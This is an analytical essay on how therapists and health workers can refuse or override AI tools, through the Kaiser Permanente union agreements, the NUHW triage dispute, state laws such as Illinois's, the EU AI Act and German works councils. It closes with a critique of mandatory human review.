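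What staff can refuse depends on when they join the process. Suppose patients at a clinic wait too long for a first appointment, and a manager is considering software for scheduling. Staff who join at the union's "inception" could argue that the delay comes from unfilled posts and that no software will fix it. If they joined at the managers' starting point, Kaiser would already have chosen the product, though they could still influence the training and the timetable, and perhaps have a function switched off.

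Managers had practical objections to involving staff early. Purchasing decisions can include confidential financial terms, evaluating products can take specialised knowledge, and union representatives have little spare time. Managers also wanted to introduce new technology quickly. The unions replied that leaving staff out also causes delays, because nobody notices a tool's flaws until people try to work with it.

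One manager warned that a contractual promise of involvement from inception could lead to many grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract. Ideas and trials start all over the organisation, so it would be hard to prove that staff had joined early enough. The criticism is fair because "inception" is vague, but grievances also give staff a way to enforce a promise. The two sides could have set a clear deadline for involving staff, such as the day before Kaiser signs a contract with a supplier.

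The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), commits the parties to incorporating employees' input into the technology "lifecycle" and does not use the word "inception". The lifecycle "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. Because of the word "may", Kaiser could involve employees only in training and evaluation and still argue that it had kept the agreement.

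### What the Alliance task force may do

The agreement creates a national task force with five labour and five management members. Its powers differ somewhat by subject:

| Subject | Role of the task force |
|---|---|
| Technology affecting two or more of Kaiser's regional markets | "Share and discuss" the plans, and help solve problems during their introduction |
| Other large projects | Review them if the task force agrees to |
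| Development, implementation, communication and training | Make recommendations |
| Training plans | Offer guidance to the departments that write them |
| AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline | Discuss it if either side is concerned |

The agreement describes the task force as "a forum for early engagement to make recommendations". It does not give the task force a veto, a vote on purchases or the right to pause a tool. Kaiser does not have to follow a recommendation or explain why it has rejected one. The agreement also has no voting rule. If the task force decides by majority or consensus, the five managers can block any recommendation they oppose.

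If Kaiser decided to introduce software across California to summarise therapy sessions, the task force would hear about the plan because it affects two of Kaiser's markets. The labour members could raise clients' privacy, invite an outside expert and ask for therapists to be able to opt out. If they persuaded the managers, the task force could recommend an opt-out, and Kaiser's executives would decide whether to allow it. The labour members could also oppose the software altogether, but the agreement gives them no way to stop it. The agreement's expected outcomes include "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation" of technology, but do not include dropping an unsuitable tool.

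Recommendations can still be influential. Under the agreement, the task force is meant to include senior leaders and executives with experience in technology. If the people who approve purchases sit on it, a strong objection could change their minds before they spend any money. Kochan and colleagues urge Kaiser to appoint such people, because few of the managers in the subgroup made decisions about technology. Unions had also proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, which might have brought them closer to those decisions, but managers objected that the committees dealt with confidential and technical matters.

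The agreement says that AI should support the judgment of staff, who keep "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". This is the closest it comes to a right of override. The passage mentions "professional practice" as well as clinical judgment because the negotiators wanted to cover the expertise of non-clinical staff. The agreement doesn't specify who decides when intervening is appropriate, so a clinician and a manager could each claim that it supports them.

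Alliance members have other protections outside the task force. The task force's discussions do not replace local "impact notification and bargaining", so local unions keep their existing rights to hear about changes and negotiate over the effects. An older employment and income security agreement, still in force, protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Kaiser must also tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, though only "per local practice", and this requirement does not let the union refuse the AI.

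### Teams that can suggest AI

The agreement also gives a role to Kaiser's unit-based teams, groups of frontline workers and managers from the same department who meet regularly to improve their work. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of them. Under the agreement, they will receive training in innovation and look for problems that technology might solve. Kaiser will also improve the database of the teams' projects so that it can record ideas and make them visible to people in other regions.

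This could give therapists and other staff influence when it matters most, before anyone has chosen a product. For example, a team that wants less paperwork could describe the problem at that stage. The therapists who helped design TheraTrack had a similar opportunity, although they worked with researchers rather than an employer that planned to buy the result.

But the teams' task is to find uses for technology. The agreement has no process for a team that wants to stop using a tool, and it does not specify how the teams' ideas will reach the national task force. Kochan and colleagues suggest that the database include stalled projects as well as successful ones. This would at least let staff in one region learn that a tool had failed in another.

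### A "landmark" agreement without enforceable limits

Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark because it aims to involve workers in every phase of decisions about AI. They also write that the preamble, which contains the passages on clinical judgment and employees' input, does not establish "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". Both judgments are reasonable, because few employers have promised staff this much discussion of AI, but the agreement gives staff very little power to stop an employer from going ahead.

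The researchers' unusually close access let them report in great detail, but it is also a reason for some caution about their praise. Before the negotiations, Kochan presented both sides with a framework for involving workers, and the negotiators later drew on it. Kaiser and the Alliance could also comment on a draft of the report. The researchers disclose all of this.

It is too early to know how the agreement works. Disputes over pay led to two strikes by Alliance unions, and in February 2026 Kaiser ended national negotiations and bargained with each local union separately. But the two sides kept the AI agreement and added it to every local contract in March. They had 120 days after ratification to set up the task force, and in July Kochan and colleagues still described its launch as a next step.

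### The dispute in Northern California

NUHW's therapists in Northern California won protections for patient care after a ten-week strike in 2022. Their latest dispute with Kaiser concerns technology, layoffs, outside contractors and control over how Kaiser provides care. The union says Kaiser had already moved much of triage from licensed therapists to call-centre staff and online questionnaires.

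| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The two sides discuss technology in bargaining, and the therapists' contract expires |
| 18 March 2026 | About 2,400 therapists strike for a day, joined by more than 23,000 nurses |
| 4 June 2026 | After 34 bargaining sessions, the union has rejected Kaiser's proposed AI committee, and the two sides turn to mediation |
| 20 July 2026 | The union files a complaint about triage with California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans |
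| 21 July 2026 | San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, holds a hearing that Kaiser declines to attend |
| 11 to 14 August 2026 | Mediation produces no agreement |
| 1 September 2026 | The supervisors unanimously call on Kaiser to withdraw its demands |

On the day of the resolution, NUHW announced that its members had authorised a three-day strike but had not set a date, and that no more mediation was planned. There seems to have been no settlement, second strike or ruling from the regulator by early December 2026.

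In their resolution, the supervisors criticised three Kaiser proposals that the union calls the "Terrible Three". One is Kaiser's position on AI. Another would remove a promise that using outside providers "will NOT result in the elimination" of Kaiser's own therapists. The third would give Kaiser "sole discretion" to change its "operating and clinical models of care" in mental health.

NUHW complains that Kaiser refuses to include a contract clause against replacing therapists with software. NUHW does not quote any proposed clause that would allow replacement, so the word "demand" is somewhat misleading on AI. Leaving out the protection could have a similar effect to permitting replacement, because a union cannot enforce a promise that is not in the contract. Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Kaiser said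 at the time of the strike that AI would not replace human assessment or make care decisions. If Kaiser firmly intends this, the clause should restrict it little. But Kaiser can revise a public statement at any time, while a clause would bind it for the life of a contract, during which AI could change a great deal. Kaiser may therefore want to avoid the commitment even if it has no present plan to replace anyone.

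The demand for "sole discretion" may matter more for therapists' control than anything either side has proposed about AI. "Models of care" seems broad enough to include who does triage, how long an assessment lasts and whether a client starts with a therapist or an app. A union that accepted this wording would find it harder to object to changes to any of these, whether or not they involved AI.

### Who decides what care a patient needs?

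The two sides agree on a few facts about triage but disagree about how to interpret them. Kaiser has an online tool, which it calls an e-visit, that lets patients answer screening questions without speaking to anyone, and clerical staff who make appointments by telephone.

NUHW says in its fact sheet that only licensed therapists used to do triage. It claims that unlicensed operators now do most of it by asking scripted questions and entering the answers into an algorithm, and that the e-visit uses an algorithm to determine how much care a patient needs and how soon. Kaiser therapist Jess Metzinger demonstrated the e-visit for KTVU. It had four questions about anxiety and depression, and she said it had replaced a 15-minute call with a licensed therapist.

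Kaiser replied in a statement to KQED, reported in *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. It said that clerical staff know how to pass an emergency on to clinicians, and that the e-visit connects patients with care more quickly. It called the e-visit "an additional path to getting care" and said that every screen shows a telephone number for reaching a person. Kaiser also said that it had invested more than $2 billion in mental health facilities and provider networks since 2020, and now consistently meets the state's requirements for timely care.

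Much of this reply does not address the union's central claim. A patient who calls the number will reach a person, but that person may be a clerk. Clerks trained to recognise an emergency may still miss a less obvious problem, such as severe depression that a patient describes as tiredness. The investment figure covers facilities and provider networks, so it does not show whether Kaiser has more therapists of its own.

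The union's evidence is also incomplete. In *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, Ibarra (2026) reports that union members say they have seen no sign that licensed clinicians review patients' e-visit answers in real time, or at all. Therapists would probably know if reviewing the answers were part of their job, but a small group elsewhere at Kaiser could be doing it. Kaiser could settle the question by saying who reviews the answers and when.

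If nobody reviews the software's triage decisions, therapists have no output to override. A therapist can still correct the decision for a patient who reaches them, but never sees the patients whom the software sends elsewhere or who give up. SilverCloud's supporters could disagree with a forecast because it appeared on their screen beside the client's scores. Kaiser's therapists might have a legal right to make clinical decisions and still have no part in triage.

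### Is the triage software AI?

The public evidence does not show whether the triage software is AI, and the union's descriptions vary. Its fact sheet refers to an "AI algorithm" for telephone triage but only to an algorithm for the e-visit. The press release on the supervisors' resolution distinguishes the AI that Kaiser uses to record therapy sessions from the "algorithms" that screen patients. The union's complaint to the regulator used the phrase "a digital, automated algorithm", according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

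The four yes-or-no questions KTVU saw would not require AI. They have only 16 possible combinations of answers, so a clinician could write a recommendation for each on a single page. A program that looked up the recommendation would be an algorithm, but it would not need to learn from data. The full e-visit may ask more questions or use a statistical model.

In September 2026, Kaiser said that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians", as KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reports. This denial is compatible with much of what the union alleges. It could be true because the triage software follows fixed rules, or because Kaiser regards matching a patient with an appointment as an administrative decision. In either case, software and clerks could still have taken over work that therapists used to do.

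The complaint to the regulator alleges that Kaiser breaks state law by relying on automated algorithms and unlicensed staff to recommend care. That claim depends on whether a licensed clinician makes the recommendation, not on whether a questionnaire with fixed rules counts as AI. The definition does matter in a contract, because a clause that restricted only "AI" might not cover such a questionnaire. The Southern California clause probably would, because it refers to new technologies in general.

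*Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports workers' accounts of delays, missed diagnoses and inappropriate treatment decisions. One Kaiser therapist told the supervisors that she had seen AI make errors in patients' care. Clinicians are well placed to notice such cases, but they mostly see the patients for whom something went wrong and have no count of those who got care sooner. Therapists also have an interest in keeping the work, and Kaiser has an interest in doing it more cheaply.

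Better evidence would come from a study comparing similar patients who went through the e-visit, a clerk or a licensed therapist. It could measure how long they waited, how many needed a different kind of care from the one they first received, and how many were at risk of suicide without anyone noticing. Kaiser holds most of the records needed.

### The committee that the union rejected

In a message to staff on 11 June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said it had offered a joint committee of Kaiser leaders, mental health clinicians and union representatives to "provide input and recommendations" on AI in mental health services. Kaiser called the committee comparable to those it had negotiated with other unions, and complained that NUHW had rejected it without discussing the substance.

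NUHW's fact sheet calls the committee "powerless" because Kaiser could veto the union's appointees and ignore the committee's recommendations. Kaiser's own description supports the second point, since a committee that offers input and recommendations cannot bind anyone. By August, Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) used still weaker wording: clinicians and union representatives would "help inform recommendations". Neither message addresses the alleged veto over appointments. If the union is right about that veto, its members would have less influence than the Alliance's, because the Alliance agreement gives Kaiser no such veto over the five labour members.

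Kaiser's comparison of the committees is otherwise fair, since the Alliance task force cannot stop a tool either. But a committee without a veto is a much worse bargain for staff who are also losing job security. The Alliance unions accepted an advisory body while keeping an agreement that protects their members from layoffs when technology changes. According to NUHW, Kaiser offered its therapists a committee that was also advisory, but asked them to accept that outside providers could eliminate their jobs.

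In its August message, Kaiser also quoted praise for the Alliance agreement and attributed it to the MIT Sloan School of Management. The quotation comes from the report by Kochan and colleagues, who state that the views in it are solely their own. Kaiser did not mention that the same report found no enforceable guardrails in the agreement's preamble.

By refusing the committee, the union may have given up a chance to get information it still lacks, such as whether anyone reviews e-visit answers and how the software reaches its recommendations. NUHW could have asked for changes to the proposal, including the right to choose its own representatives, access to a list of tools, and a requirement that Kaiser answer recommendations in writing. But accepting the committee could have let Kaiser claim it had dealt with AI, and weakened the case for a clause on replacement. The union could also have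 sought both, since an advisory committee and a ban on replacing staff do not conflict.

### What it costs to refuse together

Collective bargaining lets employees refuse things that no individual therapist could, but refusing this way takes time and money. NUHW's members had been without a contract for 11 months when the supervisors voted, and had lost a day's pay by striking. By contrast, an override takes a few seconds and costs the therapist nothing if the employer tolerates it.

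They were also going without a pay rise. Kaiser has offered 17.5% over the life of the contract, starting with 5% on ratification, and refuses to backdate the increase. Kaiser estimates that a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could have received up to $5,900 more if the union had accepted earlier proposals. Each month the union holds out for a clause on AI therefore costs therapists money, including those who would be happy to use the software.

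Bargaining also combines AI with everything else in the contract. NUHW might eventually give up the clause on replacement to keep the limits on outsourcing, or accept both of Kaiser's positions in return for a larger pay rise. Such a trade could make sense for the members, but the outcome would reflect the union's priorities and its strength at the time, and would be little evidence of whether the software was good for patients.

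So far, the therapists have managed to reject the committee, which cannot easily exist without them, but not the changes to triage, which Kaiser can continue without their cooperation. Session recording may fall between the two. The union says Kaiser already uses AI to record sessions, but has not said publicly whether a therapist or client may decline. If therapists have to switch the recorder on, they could refuse together far more effectively than they can refuse a questionnaire that patients complete at home.

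The union has also looked for allies. Nurses from a different union joined the March strike, and Vinasco (2026), in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*, reports that nurses planned further pickets over staffing and AI for 1 September, the day the supervisors voted. Kochan and colleagues similarly credit the Alliance's result to the unity of its member unions, and believe none of them could have achieved it alone.

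San Francisco's support could matter because the city is a large Kaiser customer. KQED reports that the city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in the previous year. The resolution urges Kaiser to change its position but does not require it to. The city would have more influence if it made therapist-led triage a condition of its next employee health contract, but the supervisors have not announced a plan to do so.

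The regulator has more direct power. In 2023, Kaiser agreed to a $200 million settlement with the Department of Managed Health Care over access to mental health treatment. According to NUHW, clinicians' testimony helped start the investigation. That case concerned delays in care, not software, so the department could judge the triage system differently. But it shows that therapists' complaints can contribute to action against their employer outside contract bargaining. A ruling against Kaiser could restore triage by licensed clinicians even if the union never wins its clause on AI.

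## Laws that reserve therapeutic decisions to licensed people

A statute can cover every therapist in a state, including those who work alone, while a union contract limits AI only for the staff it covers and only until it expires. Since 2025 several American states have passed laws that reserve therapeutic decisions to licensed people, and most of these laws also restrict what therapists may let software do. The European Union mainly regulates the systems and the organisations that use them. German law gives elected staff representatives a say before employers introduce certain technology.

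### What Illinois allows and forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* came into force on 1 August 2025. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act's definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other groups, but not physicians, so its limits on how professionals use AI do not apply to psychiatrists.

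Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as billing, and for what the act calls supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes. Neither may involve "therapeutic communication", a broad term that includes giving guidance, offering reassurance and working out goals with a client. The rules for particular uses are:

| Use of AI | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | Allowed |
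| Therapy notes and other supplementary support | Allowed, but the client must consent in writing if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations | Allowed only with the therapist's review and approval |
| Independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Therapeutic communication directly with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

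A violation can cost up to $10,000, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

The ban on detecting emotions or mental states has no exception for output that a therapist checks. It would probably rule out software like SimClinician, which rates depression from a recorded interview. The act neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids SilverCloud's forecasts. Its examples of supplementary support include analysing "anonymized data" to track progress, and a forecast about a named client is not anonymous, but the list of examples is open-ended.

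### A treatment plan drafted by software

Suppose a counsellor in Chicago sees a client who has panic attacks on trains. Software records the session, writes the notes and drafts a treatment plan of 12 weekly sessions in which the client gradually returns to train travel.

Before using the software on the recording, the counsellor must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and the client must agree. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. If the counsellor instead typed a few notes from memory into ChatGPT, the act's consent rule would not apply, but confidentiality law still would.

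The counsellor must then review and approve the plan. If the client recently fainted on a platform, the counsellor might remove the train journeys until a doctor has looked into the fainting. The act protects the client by requiring that somebody has the chance to override the software in this way. If the software emailed the plan to the client first, the counsellor would have broken the rule on review and probably also the ban on therapeutic communication by AI. The counsellor would also break the law by letting the software infer depression from the client's voice, even if the inference is correct.

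The act does not define "review and approval". It sets no minimum time for review, and it does not require the software to show which parts of the session led to which parts of the plan. A counsellor who clicks "approve" after five seconds, without checking the draft against the transcript, might still claim to have complied.

The act also does little for a counsellor who does not want to use the software. Clients can refuse to let AI process a recorded session, but therapists have no matching right against their employer. A counsellor could refuse an instruction to let plans go out unread, because following it would be illegal. An instruction to use the software and approve 30 plans a day would be harder to refuse. The limits on AI use apply to the licensed professional, so the counsellor could be penalised for a workflow that the clinic's management designed.

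### Enforcement so far

IDFPR (2025), the Illinois department that licenses therapists, announced that it would investigate suspected violations and issue fines for those it confirmed. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that enforcement depends on complaints from the public, and that the chatbot provider Ash Therapy blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules. No fine under the act seems to have become public by early December 2026.

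The act's visible effect has therefore been on a company that offered AI to the public. Complaints are a poor way to detect careless review, because a client who receives a plausible treatment plan cannot tell how long the therapist spent reading it.

### Similar laws in other states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law is narrower than a ban, since it only prohibits advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a compilation published by an app company. Moen reports that Nevada also restricts clinicians' use of AI in direct care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah, according to Moen, permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and do not sell users'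 health information.

Four of the laws passed in 2026 resemble the Illinois act but treat the drafted plan somewhat differently. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) became law in April, and the law firm Orrick summarises its requirements. The others are the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026).

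| State | In force since | Rule for an AI-drafted treatment plan | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | A professional must review and approve any mental health services | Professional discipline; the attorney general and private parties can sue companies |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | AI may not "determine" the plan | The state health office investigates |
| Maine | 14 July 2026 | A professional must review and approve it | Professional discipline; possibly unfair trade practices law |
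| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | A professional must review and approve it | Professional discipline |

Rhode Island's wording seems to let software draft a plan as long as the therapist decides what goes into it. Vermont has also asked an advisory council to report by 15 January 2027 on how the state should regulate mental health professionals' use of AI, so its rules may soon change.

Unlike Illinois, Colorado bars therapists from turning away clients who refuse AI recording. In other respects, Colorado's act is more permissive. It lets AI take part in therapeutic communication if the therapist is present in real time, and it does not ban using AI to detect emotions. It also exempts therapists' use of many tools, including those for homework, progress tracking and session summaries, if the tool does not diagnose or treat disorders and discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. TheraTrack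 could qualify. If it did, Colorado's duty to review AI output would not cover its summaries, although a therapist who relied on a bad one would still have ordinary professional duties.

### California and the right to disagree

California nearly adopted a stricter law. Its bill on AI in psychotherapy, SB 903, passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but left the interpretation to a professional, according to Azra Bihorac's article for Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He thought its restrictions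 were too broad, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have addressed a gap in the Illinois act by protecting health workers from retaliation when they overrode clinical decision support. National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union, argued for the bill. The California Hospital Association opposed it, arguing in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". The association also objected, in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, that the bill would have prevented a hospital from taking action against a worker even when an override harmed a patient.

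The first objection is the less convincing one, because clinicians with full authority can still face pressure not to use it, as Penda's rankings showed. The second is serious, because some overrides are mistakes. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it would have required California's Labor Commissioner to judge clinical standards, which is outside that office's expertise. A new bill could meet this objection by having the boards that license clinicians decide such disputes.

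Newsom did sign AB 1979. According to Bihorac, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care, and it bars AI from performing licensed functions on its own. California's clinicians therefore have general legal protection for their judgment, but not the specific protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have added.

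### Who is liable when the therapist approves a bad plan?

Suppose the client in Chicago mentioned a past suicide attempt, the software left it out of the plan, and the counsellor approved the plan without noticing the omission. Under the Illinois act, the counsellor has "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". The act does not stop an injured client from suing the software company as well, but it has no rule for dividing the blame between the company and the counsellor.

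Rhode Island tried to divide this responsibility. The amended text of its act makes therapists responsible for clinical judgment and reasonable oversight, but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". This helps a therapist whose software fails in a way that no user could have noticed. It helps less with the omitted suicide attempt, because although the omission was in the vendor's output, the therapist exercised clinical judgment in approving the plan.

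Colorado's act states that "nothing in this section" makes therapists liable for defects attributable to a developer or deployer. This protection is narrow because it appears in the part of the act about advertising and consumer protection, while the duty to review output is in another part. It also doesn't remove existing liability, including for malpractice.

If a company's software gives dangerous advice and a clinician fails to override it, the company might argue that the clinician's failure was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the harm. The amended text of AB 2575, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including hospitals. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Bihorac points out that his veto message does not discuss this provision. Companies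 in California can therefore still try the argument, though courts may reject it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that make AI systems and on the organisations that use them. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, a maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

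- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That goes further than Illinois law, under which a therapist may have to review output without having authority over how the clinic has set up the software. But Article 14 covers outputs and the decision whether to use the system in a particular situation. It does not give a clinician the right to remove a model input or make an employer cancel a contract.

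The EU AI Act treats a clinical tool as high-risk in two main cases. The first is when the tool is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs one in the EU, so a tool that predicts a client's outcome or recommends a therapy would probably qualify, while one that only transcribes sessions probably would not. The second is when the act lists the tool's use as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients or recognising emotions from a person's face or voice. Emotion recognition in therapy is therefore legal in the EU under strict conditions, but Illinois forbids therapists to use it.

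The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before "subjecting" them to a high-risk system at work. A tool that ranks therapists by their clients' progress clearly triggers this duty. A tool that recommends treatments to therapists may not, because arguably the clients are subject to it and the therapists only use it. The duty gives staff a right to be informed about a system, but not a right to refuse it.

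None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. In a separate revision of the medical device rules, the European Commission has also proposed that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to those devices.

### German works councils can act before a tool arrives

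The AI Act leaves in place national laws that give workers stronger rights. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Much clinical software meets this test because it records what each user does, and Penda's AI Consult clearly would.

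If a private psychiatric hospital in Germany wanted to buy note-writing software that logs how much each therapist edits the drafts, its works council could withhold agreement until the hospital switched off the log or promised in writing not to use it in performance reviews. If the two sides could not agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair would make a binding decision. If the hospital introduced the software without an agreement or a board decision, the council could ask a labour court to stop it. Kaiser's therapists have no comparable right under the advisory committee Kaiser offered them.

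Employers must also inform the council about planned uses of AI early enough for its suggestions to matter. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense, which partly answers Kaiser managers' objection that evaluating technology takes specialised knowledge.

These rights have several limits:

- The veto in section 87 depends on monitoring. A council that thinks the software writes bad treatment plans has no veto on that ground, although it can use its bargaining power over the log to raise the issue.
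- The conciliation board can approve the software over the council's objections, usually with conditions. The council can delay and shape a tool more reliably than it can block one for good.
- Software that gives the employer no data may escape the rule. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did there.
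- Many workplaces have no works council, and self-employed therapists cannot have one. Public and church-run hospitals come under separate rules on staff representation.

A works council also represents all employees, so it can trade away something therapists care about for something that matters more to other staff.

### Does mandatory review legitimise bad systems?

The American laws and Article 14 rely heavily on people to catch a system's errors. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people mostly can't. Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected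 of them. People defer to wrong advice, override right advice, and are bad at judging whether advice is right.

Green also concludes that when the law treats ineffective human review as a safeguard, the review makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer every complaint about the algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and that human takes the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

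The Illinois act fits this description fairly well. It makes the therapist fully responsible for AI output and does not require anyone to show that the software drafts good plans or that therapists notice bad ones. Experiments on overreliance, mostly with doctors, also support Green's first claim.

Defenders of these laws can fairly reply that the laws do not rely only on catching errors. The bans on AI therapists and AI emotion detection do not depend on anyone's vigilance, and a client with a licensed therapist has someone to question, complain about or sue. Reviewers also catch some errors, as physicians did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Article 14 makes designers take automation bias into account, and Article 26 requires reviewers to have authority, so neither relies entirely on the reviewer's willpower. But being "aware" of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since doctors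 who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still followed planted errors.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. Green does not propose removing the human and letting the software decide. Like German codetermination, the proposal would move the decision to an earlier stage, but it would also cover the quality of the system. The obvious drawback is delay. A small clinic could not run a trial before buying a note-writing tool, so the evidence would have to come from the maker or a regulator.

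There is little evidence on how carefully people review software output in ordinary work, and some of it is discouraging. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Those doctors worked for an insurer and had no patients in front of them, so therapists may well take more care. But the case shows how an organisation can have a qualified person sign every decision without that person reading the file. Penda's first weeks with AI Consult also showed that making clinicians acknowledge an alert does not make them act on it.

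No study seems to have examined how therapists in Illinois review AI-drafted plans. A clinic could test this by removing something important, such as a client's suicide attempt, from a few drafts and counting how many therapists approve them. Someone would have to intercept the altered plans before they reached clients, and the clinic would have to promise not to discipline anyone over the results. If most therapists missed the omissions, the clinic would have reason to give them more time to review drafts or to stop using the software for treatment plans.
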